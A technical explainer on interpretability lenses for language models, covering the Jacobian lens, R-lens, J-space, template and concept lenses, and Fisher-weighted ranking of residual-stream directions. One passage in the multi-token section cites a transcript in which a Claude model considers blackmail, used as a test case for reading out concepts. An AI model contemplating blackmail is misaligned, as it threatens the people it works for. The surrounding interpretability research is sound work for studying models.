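Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens applies a matrix to the hidden state before $W_U$, but this matrix is computed from the model's derivatives instead of being trained to predict the output.

### From one prompt's derivative to an average

Suppose we add a tiny vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, then let the model run on. The final residual stream shifts at position $t$ and, because later positions attend to earlier ones, at every later position $t'$ too. If $\delta$ is small enough, each shift is

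$$\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\,\delta .$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes with one coordinate of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up a concept with the use that the prompt makes of it. On the planet prompt, later layers turn planets into colors, so strengthening "Mars" at a middle layer might mainly raise the logit of "red". In most other text, strengthening "Mars" should make the model slightly more likely to say "Mars" at some point. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore averages the Jacobian over many prompts, over source positions $t$, and over all current and later target positions $t'$:

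$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}} \Big\rangle_{t' \ge t},$$

where the angle brackets denote this average. The result is one $d \times d$ matrix per layer, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The readout uses it in place of all the later layers:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h^{(\ell)})\big).$$

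Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix $I$ gives the logit lens, so a quick way to test an implementation is to check that its output with this setting matches the logit lens exactly.

Each vocabulary token gets its own lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. In models whose final normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, the gain belongs in the vector. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write the vector for token $w$ as

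$$v_w = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma\, u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of $W_U$ and $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. The rest of the normalization divides every token's score by the same number, so the ranking depends only on the inner products $v_w \cdot h^{(\ell)}$.

### Fitting the matrix

Backpropagation finds the derivative of one number with respect to everything that came before it. To fit the lens, one runs the model on a prompt and stores its hidden states. One then sums coordinate $i$ of the final residual stream over all positions and runs a single backward pass from that sum, which gives the sum's gradient at every layer and source position. Averaging these gradients over source positions gives row $i$ of each layer's matrix. One repeats this for all $d$ coordinates, then averages the matrices over prompts.

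The procedure sums over target positions instead of averaging over them as in the definition, but this only multiplies $J_\ell$ by a constant, which the final normalization removes. Positions before $t$ need no special handling because this kind of transformer never passes information from later positions to earlier ones, so those derivatives are zero.

Computing the average Jacobian therefore takes $d$ backward passes per prompt, however many layers one wants to read. The Claude study used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. For a model with $d = 4{,}096$, that would take about 4.1 million backward passes, run in batches. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 prompts took about 11 hours on one A40 GPU, and estimates that 1,000 prompts would take about 110 hours. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid,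 2026) reports fitting all layers of Qwen3.6-27B on 1,000 prompts in about three hours, using newer B200 GPUs. Once the matrix is computed, a readout takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

Someone who needs only a few readings can avoid building the full Jacobian matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes the product of a Jacobian and a single vector directly, in a constant number of passes instead of $d$. Computing the lens vector for a single token takes only one backward pass per prompt. *DV-Lens* (2026) applies an averaged Jacobian to the columns of a model's weight matrices, rather than to hidden states, to see which tokens each set of parameters tends to promote.

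### Why a derivative differs from a regression

Another way to get a $d \times d$ matrix is to collect pairs of hidden states, one from layer $\ell$ and one from the last layer, and fit a linear regression to predict the second from the first. The regression and the average Jacobian both approximate the later layers by a linear map, but the two maps can be very different.

Suppose the strength $x$ of "basketball" in a hidden state is always 0 or 1, and a later layer adds "NBA" whenever $x$ is above 0.5. A regression from $x$ to "NBA" has a slope of 1 because the two always appear together. The derivative is 0 because a small change in $x$ from 0 or 1 doesn't cross the threshold. The regression therefore includes what the later layer usually computes, which the derivative leaves out.

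Other positions in the text can also make the regression slope differ from the derivative. Suppose the final state is $y = x + g$, where $g$ is what attention heads bring in from earlier words. Those words are usually about the same topic, so $g$ tends to vary with $x$. Say it averages $0.8x$. The regression slope is then 1.8, while the derivative with respect to $x$, with the earlier words held fixed, is 1.

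Suppose a hidden state for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" contains "basketball". A regression would favor whatever tends to accompany basketball by the last layer, while the derivative shows what the model would become more likely to output if "basketball" were slightly stronger in that state.

Like an ordinary regression, the tuned lens learns from correlations between hidden states and outputs. This sets it apart from the Jacobian lens, and the difference shows on the planet prompt. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward (the Claude study numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth). The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", and then "red".

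Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, identify a case in which the two maps coincide. If the final state is a smooth function $f$ of the hidden state $h$, and $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),\,h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of the best linear regression. In the threshold example, if $x$ had a bell-shaped distribution, it would sometimes fall close to 0.5, where a small push does switch "NBA" on. Including those steep slopes in the average raises the mean derivative to the regression slope.

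On this account, the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's average future final state. Yan and colleagues describe two sources of error: the curvature of $f$, which no linear map can follow, and real hidden states not being exactly Gaussian. They measured Qwen3-8B and found that both errors shrink in layers closer to the output. They offer this as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

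The Gaussian assumption is a weak point. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that transformer hidden states are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The lemma also treats the final state as a function of one hidden state alone. In the example $y = x + g$, the regression slope stays at 1.8 and the Jacobian slope at 1 even if $x$ and $g$ are both Gaussian, because the Jacobian lens holds $g$ fixed while the regression lets it vary with $x$. If the lens were close to the best linear predictor, it would probably predict outputs well, but in the Claude study it predicted the next token worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. So the lemma explains how the two methods are related, but it probably doesn't explain why the Jacobian lens works.

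### Which directions survive the averaging

Averaging can destroy information. If a direction pushes the final state one way in one prompt and the opposite way in another, the two effects cancel. Ostrow and colleagues build their own explanation on this. For a unit vector $v$ in the residual stream, they write the strength of its effect after averaging as a product:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

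The magnitude $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect, whichever way it points. It is large for directions that later layers amplify and that keep their influence over many tokens. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau(v)$ and the context coherence $\rho_c(v)$ both lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence measures how well the effects on different later positions agree. A document's topic should score high, and the current word's part of speech should score low because it changes from token to token. Context coherence measures how well the effects agree between prompts. It falls if the model handles a concept differently after a sentence such as "today is opposite day".

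None of these quantities depends on how much the hidden states vary along $v$, so in the lens a direction that accounts for almost none of the variance can be among the strongest, and one that accounts for most of it can disappear.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Several hidden variables generated each sequence, and the researchers controlled how long each variable persisted, how fast it changed, and how consistently it appeared in the tokens. The lens ranked the variables largely in the order the theory predicted. The match was looser when they varied consistency between contexts, and they ran no such test on a real language model. The theory also suggests a new family of lenses that weight later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency instead of averaging them equally. In the toy models, these lenses picked out variables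 that changed at that rate. In a language model, they might recover fast-changing information such as syntax, which the ordinary lens averages away.

Wang and Reid observed this kind of cancellation in full-sized models. In Qwen3.6-27B, they used an average Jacobian to carry hidden states across 39 layers. The top token of the result matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, but on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the unstated "Italy" was still detectable. They conclude that a few directions on which prompts agree can survive when the rest of the vector cancels out, and that overall agreement with the output is the wrong test for a lens. The "Italy" evidence comes from one riddle, but the conclusion fits the formula above.

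### Choices in the recipe

The definition takes derivatives of the last layer, but the default lens in the Claude study stops one layer earlier. Including the last layer sometimes put irrelevant tokens into the readouts, possibly because that layer specializes in adjusting next-token probabilities, but it made little difference to the scores. The choice of target mattered far more in Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times in a row. When Wang and Reid took derivatives of the final output, the readouts showed punctuation throughout the first three loops. Meaningful content appeared from the second loop on when they instead took derivatives of the end of each loop, so a readout without meaningful content can mean that the lens has the wrong target.

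A change to a hidden state can affect both what later attention heads copy and which positions they copy from. In the Claude study, researchers tried a version that holds attention patterns fixed by blocking derivatives through them. This sometimes increased the effect of ablating the lens vectors. They also tried replacing the mean over prompts with a median. The versions performed similarly overall, though the mean and the second-to-last layer were slightly better for finding known intermediates.

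Another option is to keep only the effect on the current position ($t' = t$) or only the effects on later ones ($t' > t$). In the Claude study, the current-position version scored only mildly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain seems to come from including future tokens. This is plausible because a concept the model has just recalled is seldom the next word but often appears a few words later. However, the scores may understate the current-position version's advantage over the logit lens, because they count a success at any layer, and an intermediate is often still present in the later layers, where the logit lens also works.

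Yan and colleagues got a different result on Qwen3-8B. Their score counts the layer-position pairs where a known intermediate ranks in the top ten. The ordinary Jacobian lens averaged 18.7. Keeping only current positions reduced this to 17.1, and keeping only later positions to 15.0, so the current position contributed more than later ones. The importance of future tokens may therefore depend on the model or the scoring method.

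They also found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the derivatives' total squared size. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a near neighbor, and others involve a few positions that affect or respond to much of the text. Building the lens from only the top 20% of pairs raised the average score to 22.1, while keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. On multi-step factual questions such as the planet prompt, the score fell slightly with the top 20%, from 16.6 to 16.4. They describe the work as unfinished.

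The lens needs little text. In the Claude study, a lens built from ten prompts was better at finding intermediates than both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest improvements. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also varied the number of prompts, using a model that reads both images and text, and compared how the lens vectors were arranged in different layers. A broad division between early and late layers appeared with a single prompt, and the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000.

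The language of that text matters much more than its amount. He and colleagues fitted separate Jacobian lenses on English and Chinese text and applied them to the same hidden states. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language differed on only 1–10%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses differed on 51–80% of prompts, and tripling the number of fitting texts barely changed this. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed "伦敦" (London).

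English words in a Jacobian lens's output are weak evidence that a model "thinks in English", because the English may come from the text used to fit the lens. The words can still express the right concept. He et al. broke the rows of $W_U$ into shared components, so that "London" and "伦敦" could have some in common. Where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token, the same component still contributed most to both tokens in 44% of cases for Qwen and 60–61% for Ministral. For questions about language, it is sensible to fit the lens in more than one language and report only what the versions share.

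### The R-lens

A derivative at an early layer has to pass backward through dozens of later layers, where errors can build up. The R-lens keeps the Jacobian lens's definition and readout formula but changes three steps of the backward pass. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The method is designed to make the derivative times the input equal the output at every step, so that no contribution is lost or counted twice.

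Normalization breaks this rule because it divides a vector by its own size. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the true derivative along the vector is zero. The backward pass therefore loses the contribution of the hidden state's own direction. The R-lens treats the size as a constant, which makes normalization a linear rescaling.

The activation function in many feed-forward networks is $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,s(z)$, where $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 2$, its value is 1.76 and its true derivative is 1.09. Multiplying that derivative by the input gives 2.18, which is larger than the function's value. The R-lens treats $s(z)$ as a constant, so the derivative becomes 0.88 and the product is 1.76, equal to the function's value.

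These networks also multiply two signals, $g \times u$, one of which gates the other. The ordinary derivative assigns the full product to $g$ and again to $u$, for a total of $2gu$. The R-lens assigns half the product to each, so the total is $gu$.

These changes don't alter the model's output and add negligible overhead. The R-lens leaves attention unchanged. In mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, it also treats the routing weights as constants.

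But the matrix is no longer an average of true derivatives. It describes how much of the final state comes from a given part of the hidden state, not exactly what a small change to that part would do. Ablation is needed to test whether its directions matter more to the model. The R-lens tends to give clearer tokens in early layers, which suggests that at least some of the noise in the Jacobian lens's early readouts comes from the lens rather than a lack of readable content.

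### J-space

A hidden state can be described as a combination of the lens vectors at its layer. There are more vocabulary tokens than dimensions, so these vectors typically span the entire residual stream, not just a smaller subspace of content the model could put into words. If any combination were allowed, every possible hidden state would count as such content.

The Claude study therefore limits the combinations. J-space is the set of points that one can reach by adding up at most $k$ lens vectors, none of them with a negative weight:

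$$\mathcal{F}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_i \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because they found that only about 25 lens vectors are meaningfully active at once. They call the exact choice somewhat arbitrary.

With $k = 1$, J-space is a set of rays from the origin, one for each token. The sum of a point on the "Mars" ray and a point on the "red" ray generally lies on neither ray. A subspace would have to contain that sum, as well as the negative of each point on the "Mars" ray. With larger $k$, each choice of $k$ tokens gives a cone, and J-space is the union of these cones. The sum of two points in J-space can require up to $2k$ tokens to represent, so it usually falls outside J-space.

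To find the J-space part of a hidden state, the researchers use gradient pursuit, which searches for a small set of lens vectors whose weighted sum comes close to the hidden state. The tokens it selects differ from the top tokens of an ordinary readout. A readout might list "Mars", "mars" and "Martian" together because their lens vectors are similar, but once gradient pursuit has selected one of them, adding the others does little to improve the approximation. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states at any layer. By Ostrow and colleagues' argument, it could still have a large effect on the output.

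The study also proposes a way to compare two such spaces, for example from lenses fitted by different recipes. Let $d_{\mathcal{F}}(x)$ be the distance from a hidden state $x$ to the nearest point of $\mathcal{F}$. The distance between $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ is then

$$\Delta(\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{G}) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(d_{\mathcal{F}}(x) - d_{\mathcal{G}}(x))^2\big]}.$$

Two spaces count as close if they fit the model's real hidden states equally well, even if they use different vectors. This standard is loose because two spaces could leave errors of the same size while capturing different parts of each hidden state.

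### Concepts longer than one token

$W_U$ has one row per token, so the Jacobian lens has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that the logit lens and the tuned lens share this limitation. On a transcript in which a Claude model considers blackmail, the top entries were the fragments "black" and "ext". A reader has to guess the rest, since "black" could also begin "black hole" or "black coffee". Averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens does not help much. Gong and colleagues note that "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

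The derivative doesn't extend easily to phrases either. The probability of a whole phrase depends on the model having already produced the phrase's first tokens, so one would have to generate those tokens before taking the derivative.

The template lens, also from the Claude study, gets around this with examples. The researchers listed about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it, without using it anywhere. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position to get $\mu_w$. The word's vector is

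$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the word is. The result is the direction that best separates passages about to say $w$ from the others. On the blackmail transcript, the template lens read "blackmail".

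Stein's lemma again gives a reason to expect something like the Jacobian lens, though the researchers acknowledge that the required assumptions do not hold exactly. The template lens shares some of the tuned lens's faults because it too learns from correlations. It sometimes gives the answer prematurely in early layers, and a few words appear in its readouts almost regardless of the text. It also needs several hundred forward passes per word and can only find words on its list. The researchers built an "oracle lens" that generates free-form phrases instead, but it requires training two additional models.

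Concept Lens, the method of Gong and colleagues, needs less preparation. It takes the top tokens from a Jacobian lens or R-lens as possible first tokens of a phrase and has the model complete each one, given the original prompt. To score a candidate such as "black hole", it places the phrase in a fixed, unrelated text, records the hidden states that follow, and compares them with the hidden state under study. The test used 2,400 prompts whose unstated intermediate step is a multi-token phrase. Averaged over five models, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 54.5% of prompts with the R-lens and 36.6% with the Jacobian lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens.

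Most of the failures occurred because the method never proposed the correct phrase. When Gong and colleagues added that phrase to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten for 80–99% of prompts. The model sees the original prompt while proposing candidates, and when given the correct first token, it completed the right phrase 89.9% of the time. A plausible phrase on the list may therefore come from rereading the prompt. Only comparing the phrase with the hidden state can show that it was already there.

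## Ranking directions by how much they move the logits

A lens assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the vocabulary, so it can produce more than 100,000 directions for a single layer. Researchers often want a short list, such as the ten directions that matter most. This requires measuring each direction's size, and the common measures can rank the same two directions in opposite orders.

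### Variance, gain and their product

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them. Researchers collect hidden states from many prompts, compute their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and take its eigenvectors. The first eigenvector is the direction with the most variance, the second has the most variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

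Researchers often use $W_U$ to label these directions, although the ranking itself doesn't use it. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses ten leading components to control sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, and multiplies them by $W_U$ to see what they encode. One end of the directions gave words such as "reasoning" and "rationale" in all three models. The other end gave a mix of agreement words ("indeed", "correct") and rare programming tokens such as "MockMvc". The paper concludes that the components contain noise as well as sycophancy. That may be right, but hidden states can also vary a lot along a direction that doesn't align with any token's unembedding vector. The direction's token list would then look like noise even if later layers used the direction.

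PCA also depends on something that has no effect on the model's output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training doesn't determine lengths and angles in this space. Let $h$ be the vector that $W_U$ receives and $w_i$ the row of $W_U$ for token $i$. The output probabilities depend only on the products $w_i \cdot h$, and for any invertible matrix $A$,

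$$(A w_i) \cdot (A^{-\top} h) = w_i \cdot h.$$

For example, one could multiply one coordinate of every $h$ by 10 and divide the same coordinate of every token vector by 10. No logit would change, but the coordinate's variance would grow a hundredfold, which could move it from the bottom of a PCA ranking to the top.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) of $W_U$, $W_U = U S V^{\top}$, doesn't use the hidden states. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the residual stream, and the matching singular value in $S$ is its gain, the size of the change in the logits when $h$ moves one unit along that direction. The matching column of $U$ shows which tokens' logits rise and which fall.

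Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed this for three models with five lines of code and no prompts. In GPT-OSS-120B, the leading direction favored punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and". In Gemma-2-2B, it favored English spellings from before the nineteenth century that use the long s, such as "myſelf". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several of the most coherent directions favored Korean characters. Miyashita calls these directions the fundamental axes of vocabulary selection and suggests that changing a few of them could steer Gemma's output. The study does not test this, and the Gemma result gives a reason to doubt it. The choice of whether to write "myſelf" seldom arises, so Gemma's hidden states may rarely move along that direction, however large the gain. Miyashita also lists only the highest-scoring tokens for each direction, but the sign of a singular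 vector is arbitrary, so the lowest-scoring tokens might be just as informative.

PCA thus measures how far the model moves along a direction, and the SVD measures how much each step changes the logits. Unembedding-weighted PCA combines them by multiplying the hidden states by $W_U$ first and running PCA on the resulting logits. Their covariance is

$$W_U\,\Sigma\,W_U^{\top},$$

and its eigenvalues are amounts of logit-space variance. In the simplest case, a direction's logit-space variance is its variance in the hidden states times the square of its gain. The rescaling by $A$ has no effect on this ranking, because it leaves every logit as it was.

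With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this covariance matrix would have 22.5 billion entries. One can avoid building it, because the $d \times d$ matrix $\Sigma^{1/2} W_U^{\top} W_U \Sigma^{1/2}$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream.

Each component also comes with two directions in the residual stream, which are easy to confuse. If $u$ is a unit eigenvector of the logit covariance with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

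$$r = W_U^{\top} u, \qquad s = \Sigma\, r / \lambda .$$

The product $r \cdot h$ measures how strongly the component is present, and $s$ is the part of the hidden state that goes with it. In ordinary PCA, $r$ and $s$ are the same. Here they generally differ, so ablating the component requires subtracting $(r \cdot h)\,s$, with $h$ measured from its average. Applying the usual ablation formula to $s$ would generally remove the wrong amount of the component, and applying it to $r$ would disturb other components.

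### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues instead wanted an inner product that makes the angles between concepts meaningful. They treat a concept as a way two words can differ, such as gender ("king" and "queen") or language ("king" and "roi"). A concept's direction is the average difference between the token vectors of pairs that differ in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They require the directions of causally separable concepts to be orthogonal under the inner product.

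This requirement leaves many inner products to choose from. They add the assumption that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. Learning that the word is French, for instance, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption still leaves $d$ free parameters. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting them and pick the simplest option:

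$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\, b .$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ is the covariance of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the method to differences between languages, describes an equivalent procedure of multiplying every token vector by $\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1/2}$ and then using the ordinary inner product. This multiplication, called whitening, makes the token vectors vary equally in all directions, so an SVD of the centered, whitened $W_U$ cannot rank directions because its singular values are all equal.

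In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues found a consistent direction for 26 of the 27 concepts they tried. To test steering, they multiplied the male-to-female direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}$ and added the result to the final hidden state for prompts such as "Long live the". The top prediction changed from "king" to "queen", while the relative probability of "king" and "King" stayed about the same. The change therefore affected gender but not capitalization, as their theory predicts. They ran these tests only at the last layer and left intermediate layers to future work.

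They also point out that most pairs of concepts are nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but this is much weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated a related analysis with categories that should not give this result. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposing directions. Nonsense categories, including one made of "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and other unrelated words, gave the same result, as did an untrained model with a random $W_U$.

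The post explains this by noting that two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude (0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$), and that whitening pushes the token vectors toward this random arrangement. Park and colleagues did find that related concepts, such as the language pairs, cluster together, which random vectors wouldn't obviously do. But French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both subtract the vector of a French word, and that alone can make them similar. The steering result is better evidence for the method than the angles are.

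The causal inner product has a close connection to unembedding-weighted PCA. Whitening the token vectors requires the opposite change to the hidden states, which become $\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{1/2} h$ so that the logits keep their values up to a common shift. The squared length of a hidden state is then

$$h^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(w)\, h = \mathrm{Var}_i(w_i \cdot h),$$

which is the variance of its logits across the vocabulary. PCA in these coordinates therefore gives the same ranking as PCA of the logits after subtracting the mean logit from each hidden state's scores. Both methods count a token the model would never produce as much as the one it is about to produce.

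### A direction with 97% of the variance and little effect

Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, A to D, with logits 5, 4, −5 and −5. The probabilities are about 73.1% for A, 26.9% for B and 0.003% each for C and D.

Suppose also that the hidden states vary along two perpendicular directions, with a standard deviation of 1 along direction 1 and 3 along direction 2. One unit of direction 1 changes the logits by (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), which raises A relative to B. One unit of direction 2 changes them by (0, 0, 1, −1), which raises C relative to D.

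The logit-space variance of direction 1 is $1^2 \times (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.5$, and that of direction 2 is $3^2 \times (1^2 + 1^2) = 18$. Direction 2 accounts for 97% of the total (18 of 18.5), so a researcher who kept only the top component would discard direction 1.

We now shift the hidden state by two standard deviations along each direction. Moving six units along direction 2 changes the logits to (5, 4, 1, −11). C rises to a probability of 1.3%, A is still clearly the most likely token, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is about 0.013 nats. Moving two units along direction 1 changes the logits to (4, 5, −5, −5). B becomes the top token, and the divergence is about 0.46 nats, 35 times as large.

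The variance along direction 2 does change the logits, but it only affects which of two extremely unlikely tokens is more likely. Vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens that are implausible in any given context, so much of the logit-space variance in a real model could come from differences among such tokens.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

The exact effect of a logit change on the output shows how to repair the ranking. If each logit $z_i$ changes by $\varepsilon_i$, the new probabilities $q_i$ are proportional to $p_i e^{\varepsilon_i}$, and

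$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\varepsilon_i} - \sum_i p_i \varepsilon_i .$$

For small changes, $e^{\varepsilon_i} \approx 1 + \varepsilon_i + \tfrac12 \varepsilon_i^2$. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives $\sum_i p_i \varepsilon_i$, which cancels the last term, plus half of

$$\sum_i p_i \varepsilon_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i \varepsilon_i\Big)^2 .$$

This is the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. A change $\delta$ to the vector that $W_U$ receives produces $\varepsilon = W_U \delta$, so

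$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} W_U^{\top} \big(\mathrm{diag}\,p - p p^{\top}\big) W_U\, \delta .$$

The matrix between the two $\delta$s is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a probability distribution is to its parameters. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to define distances between hidden states, on the grounds that ordinary distance ignores the model's output distribution.

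In the example, one unit of direction 1 has a probability-weighted variance of 0.197. One unit of direction 2 has 0.000066, or 0.0006 after multiplying by its variance of 9. Direction 1 now accounts for 99.7% of the total. The measures covered so far divide the two directions as follows:

| Measure | What it treats as large | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA of hidden states | Variation of the hidden states | 10% | 90% |
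| SVD of $W_U$ (squared gain) | Logit change per unit step | 20% | 80% |
| SVD of whitened $W_U$ | Nothing, since all directions are equal | 50% | 50% |
| PCA after multiplying by $W_U$ | Variation of the logits | 3% | 97% |
| Fisher weighting | Variation of the probable tokens' logits | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The Fisher matrix is a covariance of token vectors, like $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$, except that it weights each token by its current probability. If the model gave every token the same probability, the two matrices would be identical. The causal inner product and PCA of centered logits can thus be seen as measuring the effect on a model that considers all tokens equally likely. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that the causal inner product doesn't depend on the input.

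Fisher weighting also removes uniform logit shifts. A direction that raises all four logits by 1 per unit, with a standard deviation of 3, would add 36 to the 18.5 of logit-space variance and rank first, with 66% of the total. Yet it changes no probability, and its Fisher weight is zero because a constant has no variance. Subtracting the average token vector from every row of $W_U$ before running PCA after $W_U$ or an SVD of $W_U$ also removes these shifts. Miyashita did not do this, so part of the gap between the first two singular values in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 135.4 and 22.9, may be a shift common to most tokens.

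Saturation is harder to deal with. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely affect the output, so every direction gets a Fisher weight close to zero. If A and B were the only tokens, the effect of slightly changing the difference between their logits would be proportional to $p_A p_B$, which is 0.20 in the example but 0.0001 when A's probability is 99.99%. A ranking averaged over many prompts therefore mostly reflects the positions where the model is uncertain.

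A large change along a low-weight direction can still affect the output. For the shift of two standard deviations along direction 2, the true divergence is eleven times the 0.0012 nats that the approximation predicts. Shifting another 1.3 standard deviations would lift C above A. If the hidden states were normally distributed, C or D would be the top token in about one in 1,200 cases. For direction 1, the approximation gives 0.39 nats for a shift either way, while the true divergence is 0.46 nats for a downward shift and 0.27 nats for an upward shift. Fisher weighting is useful for choosing which directions to test, but the reported result should be the KL divergence from the actual intervention.

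The formula so far applies to the vector that $W_U$ receives, after the final normalization. To apply it to the residual stream before normalization, the formula must also include the normalization's derivative. That derivative is zero for a change that only lengthens the hidden state, even though multiplying the change by $W_U$ can give large logit values.

Normalization can also make a direction that $W_U$ maps to zero affect the logits. If a vector in that direction is perpendicular to the hidden state and equally long, adding it makes the state $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. Normalization then divides every logit by $\sqrt{2}$, and the probability of A in the example falls from 73% to 67%. Neither unembedding-weighted PCA on unnormalized states nor the Fisher formula detects this, because the effect vanishes for very small steps.

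Even with normalization included, this ranking measures only a direction's direct effect on the next-token logits. A direction in a middle layer may act mainly through later layers or by influencing the prediction of later tokens, and the product $W_U \delta$ includes neither effect.

### Extending the weighting to earlier layers

The remedy is the same derivative that the Jacobian lens uses. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the vector that $W_U$ receives with respect to the hidden state at layer $\ell$, then a small change $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ changes the logits by about $W_U J \delta$, and

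$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^{\top} W_U^{\top} \big(\mathrm{diag}\,p - p p^{\top}\big) W_U\, J .$$

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (February 2026) analyzed only the output layer and left intermediate layers to future work. *FishBack* (May 2026) carried the Fisher matrix back through the later layers in this way to steer a model at intermediate layers.

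*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested how well $G$ predicts the effect of an intervention in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Picozzi made small changes to hidden states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network and compared the measured KL divergence with the prediction. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. This confirms that the formula works for small changes, as expected from calculus, and that real models are smooth enough for it to be useful. The test doesn't cover ablations and swaps, which make much larger changes.

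Testing one direction $\delta$ takes much less compute than computing $G$ in full. A single derivative computation gives $J\delta$. Multiplying it by $W_U$ gives the change in every logit, and the probability-weighted variance of those changes is $\delta^{\top} G \delta$.

To rank directions over a dataset, one computes $G$ for each prompt, averages the results to get $\bar{G}$, and takes the eigenvectors of $\Sigma^{1/2}\,\bar{G}\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states. Averaging the probabilities before computing $G$ can give misleading results. Suppose the model puts all its probability on A for half the prompts and on C for the rest. The averaged probabilities are split evenly between A and C, so they give a large Fisher weight to the direction that separates the two, even though a small step along it doesn't change the output on any of the prompts.

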